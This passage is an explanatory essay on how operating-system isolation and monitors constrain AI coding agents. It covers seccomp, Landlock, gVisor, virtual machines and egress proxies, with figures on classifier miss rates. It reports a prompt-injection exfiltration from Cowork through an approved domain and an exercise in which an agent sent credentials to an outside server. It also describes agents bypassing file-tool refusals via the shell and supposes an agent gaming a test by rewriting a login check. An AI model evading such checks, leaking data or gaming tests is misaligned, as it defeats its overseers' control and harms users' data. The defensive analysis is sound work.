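# How operating-system isolation narrows what an AI agent's monitor must watch

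## What operating-system isolation restricts and what a monitor watches

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. An ordinary program runs the model in a loop until the model reaches a goal or runs out of steps. If one of the tools is a command shell, the agent can do more or less what a person at the same keyboard could, such as read files, install software and send data to other machines. Organisations that run such agents protect themselves with isolation and monitoring. Isolation uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit what the agent's code can reach, whatever the code's purpose. A monitor, which may be a simple program, a second model or a person, checks what the agent does and can block an action or raise an alarm.

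Time-sharing computers ran programs from many users side by side in the 1960s, and the engineers who had to isolate those users from one another worked out most of the vocabulary that people now apply to agents. Monitoring a language model's conduct is newer and less settled than isolation. The open question is which harms isolation can rule out, so that nobody has to look for them, and which harms somebody must still judge case by case.

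### From a line of text to an effect

A software company might use a coding agent to repair a failing test. The operator gives the agent a workspace folder with a copy of the code, access to a package mirror (a company server with copies of public software libraries), and access to one outside API, an interface that lets programs read and write bug reports in the team's issue tracker. The machine also has things the task does not need, including a file of cloud credentials, several other projects and a route to the rest of the internet.

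Suppose the test fails because a library is missing. The model writes text that names the shell tool and contains the command `pip install -r requirements.txt`, which installs the libraries listed in a file. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and its relatives. The runtime, the ordinary program around the model, parses the text, extracts the tool and its arguments, executes the call and appends the result to the messages that the model reads on its next turn. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agent-execution boundary" for the point where a decision turns into an action. A well-built system can still check, delay or block the action there.

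The runtime then starts a shell, and the shell asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to create a new process and load the installer into it. Nearly everything the installer then does to the outside world takes the form of system calls, requests to the kernel for a service. It opens and reads `requirements.txt`. It connects to the mirror, sends a request and receives an archive, then creates folders and writes the library's files into them. If the library comes as source code, the installer may also run a build script by the library's author, and that script can start more processes that make their own system calls. Nobody could have told from the command what the script would do, because the command doesn't include the script.

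The model need not run in the same environment as these processes. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the tools that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test agents. The control program runs outside the sandbox (the isolated environment) and sends commands into it. *How we contain Claude across products*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar layout for the company's desktop agent, Cowork. Cowork at first ran the whole agent loop inside a virtual machine, so any failure during the machine's startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside. It judged the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and network available to any code the agent runs.

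Many agents load files of security guidance into the model's context. This guidance does not count as isolation in the sense used here, because only the model applies it, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text in the context can override it.

### What each mechanism stops

The operator in the example needs a boundary around what the agent's code can read, change or contact. The workspace, the mirror and the tracker fall inside it, and nearly everything else falls outside. Enforcing this boundary takes more than one mechanism.

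The bluntest of them is the system-call filter. On Linux it is called seccomp, and the kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes how it works. A process gives the kernel a small filter program, and the kernel runs it at every later system call with the call's number and arguments as input. The filter can allow the call, allow and log it, make it return an error, or kill the process. Child processes inherit the filter, so the build script is under at least the same restrictions as the installer that started it. In the example, a filter can refuse calls that no test suite needs, such as those that load new code into the kernel, which keeps the agent from exploiting bugs in the kernel code behind those calls.

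It cannot protect the credentials file, however. When a process opens a file, it passes a pointer to the memory address where the file's name is stored, and a seccomp filter may not follow pointers. The filter therefore cannot distinguish opening `requirements.txt` from opening the credentials file. The Linux kernel documentation accordingly states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." The designers accepted this limit because a filter that read the name could approve one name while another thread swapped in a different one before the kernel used it.

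The filter is also hard to write. The developers of gVisor, an isolation tool that competes with this approach, argue that a useful filter has to fit one program closely, and that a filter loose enough for most programs exposes most of the kernel. They have a product to promote, but their point applies especially to a coding agent, which runs compilers, test suites and build scripts that nobody chose in advance.

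File-access rules can apply to some files and not others. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) documents the Linux version. Each rule names a folder hierarchy and the actions permitted in it. If the policy covers a kind of action, the kernel denies that action wherever no rule permits it. The operator would let the agent read and execute files in the system folders, read and write files in the workspace, and do nothing in the home folder, so an attempt to open the credentials file would fail. A process can later add restrictions to itself but can't remove any, and its child processes inherit them all. The kernel checks permission to read or write when a process opens a file, not at each later read or write, so the runtime must apply the rules before it opens any sensitive file that the agent's code might inherit.

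Landlock restricts network access much more coarsely, because its rules specify port numbers, not destinations. The mirror, the tracker and a stranger's server can all accept connections on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, so a rule that allows the agent to reach one also allows it to reach the others.

Products differ in how they set such rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic says the policy allows reads, allows writes inside the workspace, and denies network access by default. Under that policy, the agent in the example could read the credentials file, and only the blocked network would keep it from sending the contents out. Allowing reads becomes much riskier once the operator opens the network for the mirror and the tracker.

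Another way to protect a file is to keep it out of the process's view. A namespace is a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own list of mounted folders, running processes or network interfaces. A container combines several namespaces with its own root folder and resource limits. The operator mounts the workspace into the container but not the home folder, so code that looks for the credentials finds no such path. Mounts can also limit what an agent does with the files it can see. Cowork offers read-only, read-write, and a read-write mode without deletion, which would let an agent damage a file's contents but not delete the file. Containers on one machine still share that machine's kernel, so a kernel bug that the agent's code can trigger may let it escape the container. gVisor's developers write that the program inside is "only one system call away from host compromise", whether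 it is confined by filters, file rules or namespaces.

gVisor puts a user-space kernel, the Sentry, between the agent's code and the host kernel. The Sentry reimplements Linux's system calls in a memory-safe language and passes none of them straight through. When a program requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table it keeps for the sandbox, and the host kernel receives no call. Some requests do need the host, and gVisor's *Security Model* lists the few host operations that the Sentry may perform for them. The Sentry normally accesses files through a helper process, the Gofer. To break out, an attacker would have to defeat both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. But the agent's code can still use every file and connection that the operator has configured, and gVisor leaves network policy to controls outside the sandbox.

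A virtual machine isolates the agent's code further by giving it a complete kernel of its own, on simulated hardware that a program called the hypervisor manages. Cowork's virtual machine has its own file system and process table. The host shares only the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder with it, and credentials stay in the host's keychain. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel, so they would still work even if the agent gained full administrator rights inside the virtual machine. The drawback is that a virtual machine has to boot a full system and needs memory set aside for it. gVisor's introduction calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but its security page warns that the code that simulates devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and just as exploitable.

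Egress control limits which outside destinations the agent's code can contact and what requests it can send them. The usual tool is a proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through and that checks each destination against a list. If only the mirror and the tracker are on the list, the proxy blocks a build script that tries to send data to an unknown server. Anthropic used to regard such a list as a filter on destinations. After data left Cowork through an approved domain, the company came to regard each entry as permission to use every function reachable at that domain. Its repaired proxy reads the requests to Anthropic's own API and passes only those that carry the virtual machine's own session token. For the coding agent, an entry for the tracker permits reading tickets, but also creating them and attaching files, possibly under somebody else's account.

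### What has to be trusted

Engineers had a standard for judging such mechanisms before most of them existed. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who could write programs for it and might be hostile. The panel behind Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised ones. (The word "monitor" is an accident of history here. A reference monitor applies fixed rules and belongs to isolation.) The part that does the checking has to meet three conditions:

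- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system always invokes it;
- it is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Current agents can fail the first of these conditions. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents and found that all of them enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, where a fault in one can spread to the other. Anderson reasoned from the condition on constant invocation that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small. This apparatus was later called the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the boundary to hold.

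Anderson's test case was a Honeywell operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which he judged too large to verify. He thought attacking a system was no substitute for verifying it, because a failed attack doesn't show whether the system is secure. The Linux kernel now has tens of millions of lines of source code. On a strict reading, seccomp, Landlock and namespaces all fail the third condition, because the kernel that enforces them is far too big to check completely. User-space kernels and virtual machines improve on this by reducing the part of the kernel that the agent's code can touch directly.

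| Mechanism | What must work correctly in the example |
|---|---|
| System-call filter (seccomp) | The host kernel; the filter's rules; the runtime that installs the filter before the agent's code starts |
| File-access rules (Landlock, Seatbelt) | The host kernel; the list of folders and permitted actions |
| Namespaces and containers | The host kernel; the software that sets up the container; the choice of mounts |
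| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The Sentry or, if it fails, the host kernel behind it; the container software, which must actually start gVisor |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and its simulated devices; the support programs on the host; the choice of mounts |
| Egress proxy | The proxy's code; its list of destinations; the network set-up that leaves no other way out |

Much of the right-hand column is configuration that someone has to write for each deployment. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the best-known source of advice on writing it, sets out eight design principles. One is to keep protection mechanisms small and simple, because ordinary use never exercises the forbidden paths and so never reveals flaws in them. Another is to refuse access unless it is explicitly permitted. Landlock's documentation is less strict in one respect,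 because it encourages developers to apply whatever restrictions the running kernel supports and drop the rest, so that the software still works on older systems. That is sensible for an application such as a photo viewer, but an operator who relies on a particular limit for an agent would do better to stop the run if the kernel doesn't support that limit.

The study page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* identifies two other principles as central today. Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object, which restates Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. gVisor (2019) applies least privilege to its own components. Its Gofer can access only files, so an attacker who took it over would still have no access to the host network.

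Least privilege is hard to apply to the agent itself. Few people could list in advance every file and connection that an open-ended repair job will need, and UK AISI says it is hard to predict which tools a model may need during a test. Operators therefore grant somewhat more access than the job uses. Even if they granted only what the job needs, the agent could misuse some of that access.

### What remains for the monitor

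An action by the agent's code may be forbidden, permitted and harmless, or permitted and harmful. Opening the credentials file is forbidden, so a build script that tries it fails. The download from the mirror is permitted and harmless. A permitted action can be harmful if, for example, the workspace contains real customer records that someone once copied in as test data, and the agent pastes a few of them into a public ticket to illustrate the bug. The agent might also make the failing test pass by rewriting a login check so that it always succeeds. The boundary allows both actions because the task may need actions of that kind. Both use the same system calls as legitimate work, and the harm comes from the content the agent writes.

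A forbidden action may be harmless. The test suite may have had a good reason to contact a server that nobody put on the list, in which case blocking the connection makes work for the operator without preventing any harm. The ticket example lacks what Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release that data. An agent that can read the records and write to the tracker is not confined in that sense, no matter how strong the virtual machine around it is.

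Permitted actions still have to be judged, and a monitor can do this by examining commands before they run, changed files, requests that reach the proxy, or a trace of the system calls. If the monitor is a model, it might cooperate with the agent against its operators. A trusted monitor is a model that the operators judge unlikely to work against them, and it is usually weaker than the agent it reviews. An audit is a closer review of selected actions, often by a person and often after the fact. Administrators of Cowork, for example, can retrieve its event logs afterwards, which Anthropic distinguishes from live monitoring.

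A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets pass, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions, or harmless task runs, that it flags. Anthropic gives both figures for a Claude Code mode in which a classifier model approves commands in place of the user. The classifier blocks roughly 0.4% of benign commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions. An overeager action is one where the agent does more than its user asked for, so the 17% doesn't measure how well the classifier would catch an agent that was trying to evade it.

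Whether such a rate is good enough depends on what the missed actions could do, which depends on the boundary. An operator has to settle this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. For the coding agent, that setting would have to include which folders the operator mounts, which destinations the proxy allows, and what the tracker lets a caller do.

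## The case for restricting what the agent can do

Some of the engineers who build agent products want to rely mainly on the boundary for protection and as little as possible on the monitor. Brooker, an engineer who works on agent safety and policy at Amazon Web Services, made this case most bluntly in January 2026. *Agent Safety is a Box* argues for a "strong, deterministic, exact, layer of control outside the agent" that limits which tools the agent can call and what it can do with them. Anthropic's engineers took a similar position in May 2026, after two years of shipping agents. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* does too, drawing on the experience of the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses.

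### Why a limit can replace a judgement

People use agents because they can often find another way to a goal when a conventional program would stop at a case its author did not foresee. Brooker thinks this flexibility makes it hard to guarantee safety by shaping what the agent thinks. Good prompts and alignment training help, but they only make bad actions less likely. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. Anthropic reports that single attempts against its Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark of these attacks. When attackers could adapt and try 100 times, the rate rose to 5–6%. Better models may not solve the problem, because Anthropic finds that they make fewer mistakes but also find more unexpected routes to a goal, such as searching a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

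A boundary does not depend on what the model tends to do. If the operator keeps credentials out of the sandbox, the agent's code cannot send them anywhere, whether a careless user, a confused model or an outside attacker prompted the attempt. A monitor would have to recognise each of these cases, which look different. Anthropic therefore advises developers to contain the agent before trying to steer the model.

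Blocking a forbidden effect also doesn't require interpreting the agent's behavior. Brooker imagines an agent that issues refunds. All its requests to the outside world pass through one gateway, because the environment it runs in blocks packets to anywhere else. If the gateway limits each order to one refund, for no more than the purchase price, the company can work out the most it could lose without reading any of the agent's conversations. Brooker's sample policy is looser. It lets the agent's account issue any refund below 500, without counting refunds or checking the purchase price. The gateway enforces exactly the limits written in its policy and no others, so this policy on its own would let an agent refund 499 over and over.

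Advocates therefore conclude that people can watch the agent less closely. "A tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight," Anthropic writes, and Claude Code comes with a reference container in which the agent can run unattended, without approval of each action. The company treats risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and monitoring reduce the likelihood, and the boundary limits the damage. That limit matters more as operators give agents more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now grants such access routinely. The limit also matters where nobody can supervise the agent. Most Cowork users are not programmers, and few of them could judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted Cowork's boundary to be always on.

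The conclusion holds for effects that the boundary forbids, but not for harm that the agent can do with permitted actions. The advocates mostly say little about such harm. Brooker writes much more about what agents do than about what they say, and NVIDIA's guidance treats inaccurate or manipulated output as the user's responsibility.

### When the user supplies the bad instruction

The user's intent is a poor guide to whether an action is safe when the user has been tricked. In an exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt in Claude Code. The agent sent cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Anthropic's model-level defences judge an action largely by whether the user wants it, and because this instruction came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic thinks a human contractor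 given the same script would have done the same.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in this situation. An egress control would block the upload whatever its purpose, and a file limit would stop the agent from reading the credentials. Claude Code's sandbox allows reads by default, so it would have had to rely on the egress control.

The exercise repeated one prompt 25 times, so it shows how consistently the agent followed that prompt, not how often such attacks succeed. The word "only" is also now too strong. Under the newer rules described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier that approves Claude Code's commands in auto mode should never approve sending secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks for it. Much like a boundary, this rule applies regardless of the user's intent. But the classifier has to recognise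 the upload before it can apply the rule, whereas an egress control that blocks the destination can stop the upload without recognising it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

### Why the limits belong below the tools

An agent program can check a tool call before it runs by comparing the command with a list or asking the user. NVIDIA objects that the program cannot monitor what happens once the command starts another process, such as the build script in the missing-library example. Attackers exploit this gap by reaching a restricted tool through an approved one. An operating-system limit applies to every process in the sandbox, however it started, and NVIDIA thinks such limits should make lists of banned commands unnecessary.

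Claude Code has both kinds of limit. In manual mode, the user must approve any read or write its file tools make outside the folder where the agent started. Anthropic warns in its product documentation that this is a permission prompt, so a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. With the sandbox on, the limits also cover any scripts and subprocesses the command starts, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025).

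NVIDIA considers three limits mandatory:

- no network connections except to known destinations;
- no writes outside the workspace;
- no writes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are.

The rule about configuration files exists because some of them contain commands that the agent program later runs outside the sandbox. Network limits also depend on file limits. Anthropic points out that without file limits, an agent could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

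Even an operating-system limit does little if the user can lift it with a click. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic concedes that a persuasive prompt or a tired user can get that process to run a command unsandboxed. Cowork's first version had no component that could grant exceptions. NVIDIA recommends a middle option in which no user can override company-wide prohibitions and every other exception needs a fresh approval, because a stored approval would also cover later misuse. It adds that many products sandbox only shell commands, which leaves file-editing tools and extensions unrestricted by the sandbox.

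### Agents measured against operating systems

In *Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues compared agents with operating systems and found the same gap between tools and processes. The title refers to the processor mode in which a kernel runs, with full control of the machine. Ordinary programs run in a more restricted mode. Li and colleagues argue that an agent has no such internal division. Whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether the model is following the user or a stranger's web page.

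The researchers listed operating-system mechanisms before they looked at agents, so that the list would include mechanisms agents lack. They took 116 mechanisms in 19 groups, such as files, networking and process control, from standard operating-system textbooks. They then searched product documentation, source code and research papers for each mechanism's counterpart in agents.

| Verdict | Mechanisms | Example |
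|---|---|---|
| Works essentially as in an operating system | 11 | Reading files |
| Exists, but its protection depends on the model or on a check that another route avoids | 26 | A path check in the file tool that does not apply to the shell |
| Exists, but behaves differently | 14 | Resuming a session, which restores text but not the state of running programs |
| Missing | 65 | A memory limit for each task |

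These counts are uncertain because the verdicts on 84 of the 116 mechanisms rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design, and "missing" means that they found no counterpart. They tested 25 mechanisms on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, using the same model in all three. The results matched the earlier verdict for 16 mechanisms, refined it for seven and changed it for two. The figure of 65 missing mechanisms is not a count of security holes. Most of them are protections, but the list also includes a debugger, and the researchers did not measure how often attacks succeed.

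The experiment on file writes bears most directly on where limits belong. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the workspace, even in the mode that skips approvals, but the same agent's shell wrote to the same place. When a real model drove Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. These results are not evidence against kernel limits, because the shell writes happened in the mode that bypasses such protections. Codex CLI applies a kernel sandbox in its default mode.

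Li and colleagues also point out that a sandbox encloses the agent as a whole, so it changes none of their verdicts about protection inside the agent. In all 45 runs, sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job, could write outside the workspace exactly when their parent could. Two of the three products also let the agent rewrite its own transcript when approvals were off. An operator who relies on a sandbox alone therefore gives a stranger's bug report the same potential authority as the user's own request over everything inside the sandbox.

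The researchers say that host sandboxes meet all three of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor. But they count a mechanism as verifiable if someone can check its policy in advance, which is a weaker test than the complete analysis Anderson wanted.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to the May 2026 account, and 97% according to Anthropic's figure that August. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all the prompts because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others, though plans also contain more to disagree with.

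A later experiment directly tested people's attention to permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage, but the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue. This result supports the complaint about approval prompts much better than the 93% figure does.

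The 84% figure comes from Anthropic's internal use of the sandbox in 2025 and measures the drop in permission prompts. Some drop was inevitable, because commands that stay inside the sandbox run without asking. The figure shows that users were interrupted less, but it doesn't show that the agent did less harm. Anthropic did not report how many of the eliminated prompts concerned harmful actions, or what those actions did once they ran without approval. An agent can still delete a day's work inside the workspace, and a user who would have refused the command is no longer asked.

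If users catch as few dangerous commands as the testers did, that loss is small. Fewer prompts may also help indirectly, because people who tire of prompts can turn them off. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. A sandbox that people leave on could protect them better than prompts they disable, but the 84% figure doesn't show whether it does.

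The remaining figure, that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, describes a monitor rather than a boundary. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. It missed nine, or 17%, and the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger correctly but treated something the user had said as consent. One user had asked for a proposed code change to be tidied up, which did not clearly cover overwriting the branch's history. This example supports the case for boundaries, because a limit that forbids overwriting history does not depend on interpreting what the user agreed to. But the limit would also block users who had agreed to the overwrite, so someone would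 have to decide in advance that none of them will need to overwrite history.

### Whether isolation reduces harm

Two small studies measured harm with and without isolation. In one of them, *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave a coding agent 18 tasks that contained malicious instructions and 12 that did not, and ran each task twice. They judged harm from the resulting files and network requests, not from the number of blocked calls. Without controls, 12 of the 36 attack runs did harm, while none did with a restrictive sandbox.

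The agent completed all 24 harmless runs without the sandbox but only 12 with it, because every task that needed the network failed. When the researchers allowed approved uploads again, some of the leaks returned. The sandbox configuration also included checks that could refuse an action before it ran, so operating-system isolation may not be the only reason the leaks stopped. All the runs used the same model.

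In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), Jing, an independent researcher, isolated the sandbox's effect more cleanly by comparing two versions of a system that differed only in the sandbox. The sandbox cut the number of successful attempts to get past a set of policy rules from 36 of 117 (30.8%) to nine (7.7%). It also denied six of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), mainly because it allowed writes in fewer places than the policy rules did.

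These counts come from a simulation of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing also ran 88 attempts both with and without the real sandbox. Forty-five attempts ran without it and failed with it, and none did the reverse. The paper has not yet passed peer review, but this paired test is the most direct evidence here that an operating-system limit stops actions that rules above it allow.

Anthropic's harm figures from real use also concern the classifier, and its account gives no comparable figures for the sandbox. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from who chose each one.

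The lost tasks in both studies help explain why many agents run without a boundary. Anthropic calls sandboxing high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuration and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that users have to switch on the operating-system sandbox in Claude Code. Two others, Pi and OpenCode, have no built-in sandbox.

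## The case that harm through permitted actions still has to be judged

Suppose the operator of the coding agent does switch the sandbox on and configures it well. The agent's code can then write only in the workspace and contact only the package mirror and the issue tracker. Isolation limits which actions the code can take, but not what it puts in the files it writes or the requests it sends, and that content can be harmful.

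Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, argue that conventional restrictions "lack the contextual awareness needed for versatile agents" and can also block useful work. They want to combine the restrictions with a model's judgement rather than rely on that judgement alone, because attackers can still manipulate current models through prompt injection. Brooker and NVIDIA also want a good boundary, so the dispute is about how much danger remains inside it.

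### Counting what one write can contain

Imagine a filter far stricter than any coding agent could work under. The program may make a single system call, which writes exactly 100 bytes to a file that is already open. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the number of different contents is

256^100 = 2^800 ≈ 6.7 × 10^240.

A seccomp filter can reject a write for its length but not for its contents, because it can't follow the pointer to the data. The Linux kernel documentation leaves "logical behavior and information flow" to other tools. Landlock doesn't inspect the data either, since it checks access only when a process opens a file.

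Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, and nobody could do 10^240 different kinds of damage with them. Contents also matter only if a person or program later uses them. If the operator deletes the file unread along with the sandbox, its contents make no difference. How often harm depends on contents has to be measured, but the count shows that a short list of permitted system calls still allows a great many behaviours. An operator can review the effect types one by one, but there are too many possible contents for that, so she needs either a rule that covers many of them at once or someone to judge each case as it comes up.

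### A bad change to a file the agent may edit

The coding agent might rewrite the login check to make its test pass. The operator can't prevent this by making the login code read-only, because the bug may be in that code.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from changing the agent's own configuration files, even inside folders where they may otherwise write. NVIDIA considers this limit mandatory. A list of protected paths works for these files because an agent on a repair job rarely has a good reason to change them. The login file is different because the agent has to edit it to do the job, and only some edits are harmful.

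Deletion raises the same problem. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents stay within what their users authorised, is built on the distinction between being able to delete workspace files and having permission to delete them. For tasks that involve files, fixed rules compare the final state of the files with the original and record certain operations. Where an action has to be recognised by its meaning, a language model reads the messages, tool calls and server events. Fixed rules are practical in a benchmark because its designers write the tasks and can decide beforehand what the agent should leave alone, which someone who asks an agent to find and repair an unknown fault usually can't do.

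*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) distinguishes this sort of harm from leaks. It considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. Even if the system prevents all unauthorised access, the service can harm the customer by doing its work badly or by passing the data to its owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but he noted that the wrong output is evidence of it. The rewritten login check likewise stays in the code, where a reviewer can find it if somebody looks before the company puts the code into use.

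### Misuse of a permitted service

The agent needs access to the bug tracker to read the bug report and perhaps comment on it. It might use the same access to close other people's tickets, or to announce that it has fixed a bug when it hasn't. In an example from Díaz and colleagues that involves no attacker, a user asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update", and the agent picks the wrong Mike and sends him confidential information. The agent had permission to send email but misunderstood whom the user meant.

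In security testing, evaluators may authorise an agent to attack a simulated target, but the same attack on a real company's server would be a break-in. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, concludes that "Network reachability alone does not encode authorization." It adds, however, that a written statement of scope doesn't constrain a process until somebody translates it into identities, routes, permissions and executable policy. This supports a more detailed boundary as much as it supports a monitor.

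Sequences of actions are harder to put into a policy. Jing and colleagues observe that a single tool call may look harmless while the whole series is unsafe. In the example, opening the file of customer records and posting a comment are both routine. Together they can amount to a leak, but a rule that checks each request separately would allow both. The operator could forbid all posting once the agent has opened the records. But the records are test data, so the test suite may open them on every run, and the agent would then be unable to post to the tracker after its first test.

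### Information in a permitted channel

Lampson called the problem of preventing leaks the confinement problem, and he sorted the possible leaks into three classes:

- storage channels, such as a file that the service writes and its owner later reads;
- legitimate channels, which the service has to use for its work;
- covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information at all, such as the service's effect on the speed of the machine.

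A comment on a ticket is what Lampson called a legitimate channel. His example was a service's bill to its customer. The service's owner must receive a copy, so the service could encode the customer's data in the bill. Lampson thought suitable restrictions on the form of bills would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that reducing it to zero would take much more drastic measures.

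The same arithmetic applies to the tracker. If the agent can only set a ticket's status to one of four values, each update can carry two bits, so a thousand updates can carry 2,000 bits, enough for about 37 sixteen-digit card numbers. The operator would therefore have to limit the number of updates as well as their form. Such a leak also needs a recipient who knows how to decode it. The restriction to four values completely prevents unintentional leaks such as pasting records into a ticket to illustrate a bug.

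Lampson then asked what would be sufficient to confine a program. His first condition was that the program must be unable to preserve information from one call to the next. Many agents fail this condition by design. Anthropic reports that a growing share of an agent's context persists between sessions, through memory features, mounted folders and saved state. The company worries that planted instructions will survive there, but private data from one job could also survive and reach the next.

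If a program keeps no memory, forbidding it to call any other program would be enough to stop it leaking information. Lampson rejected this rule as impractical, because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak. For legitimate and covert channels, he instead proposed "masking", in which the customer determines everything the program puts into them. This is reasonable for the bill, because the vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the amount due, and the service can refuse the job if it disagrees with that amount.

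Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson as concluding that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels slows it down unreasonably. Legitimate channels are nevertheless the harder problem for the operator of a coding agent. Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate the right amount, but an operator who has an agent write a bug report has no correct text to compare it with.

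Leaks are also harder to notice than bad work. Lampson thought the customer would generally have no sign of a leak. Anthropic similarly finds that after a malicious tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. A log that also kept the contents of each request would give an investigator more evidence, but the data would already have been sent.

### Data that left through an approved domain

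The leak from Cowork shows that data can be exfiltrated even when, in Anthropic's words, "the sandbox worked perfectly." Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work, so the company put that domain on the list of approved destinations. Outside researchers then showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could use the approved domain to steal data. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The egress proxy let the request through because the destination was on the list.

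Anthropic doesn't name the researchers, but its description matches a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor. The software developer Simon Willison publicised the demonstration on 14 January and called it a "creative workaround" (Willison, 2026). The Decoder reported in *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* that the attack required no human approval at any point.

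In the same account, Anthropic calls its custom proxy "the piece that failed". This is compatible with the sandbox having worked. The proxy enforced its list exactly, but the list permitted more than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic meant to let Cowork use the API on the user's behalf, but the list specified only the server. The proxy would have passed a test of whether it blocked every unlisted destination.

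This domain also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account, so Anthropic now treats an entry on such a list as granting every capability behind it. Entries for large public sites grant far more. Anthropic warns in Claude Code's documentation that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out, because the built-in proxy checks host names and by default doesn't examine the contents of encrypted connections. Docker, which makes container software, gives users of its agent sandbox a similar warning. A short list of domains can therefore permit many actions, even if none of the services has a flaw. Those permissions can also grow without anyone editing the list. If the tracker's owner adds a feature that sends tickets to any email address, the coding agent may gain a way to send email.

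The case is better evidence that the boundary was too loose than that a monitor would have helped. Still, Anthropic seems to go too far in maintaining that its model-level defences had nothing anomalous to catch in Cowork, just as in the exercise where an employee pasted in a malicious prompt. The employee's agent got its instructions from its own user, but Cowork's came from a file, and Anthropic itself recommends that a classifier inspect tool output before the agent reads it. Such a classifier would have had something to find, though it might have missed it.

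### Narrower permissions

Advocates of boundaries can reply that the remedy for the Cowork leak was a better boundary. The repaired proxy accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch material from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because requests from Cowork look the same to the server as requests from any other client. Permission used to depend only on a request's destination. It now also depends on whose credentials the request carries, and nobody has to judge what is in the files.

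An operator can narrow a permission further, to particular methods and particular data. For the tracker in the example, successive versions might look like this:

| What the proxy permits at the tracker | What this rules out | What the agent's code could still do |
|---|---|---|
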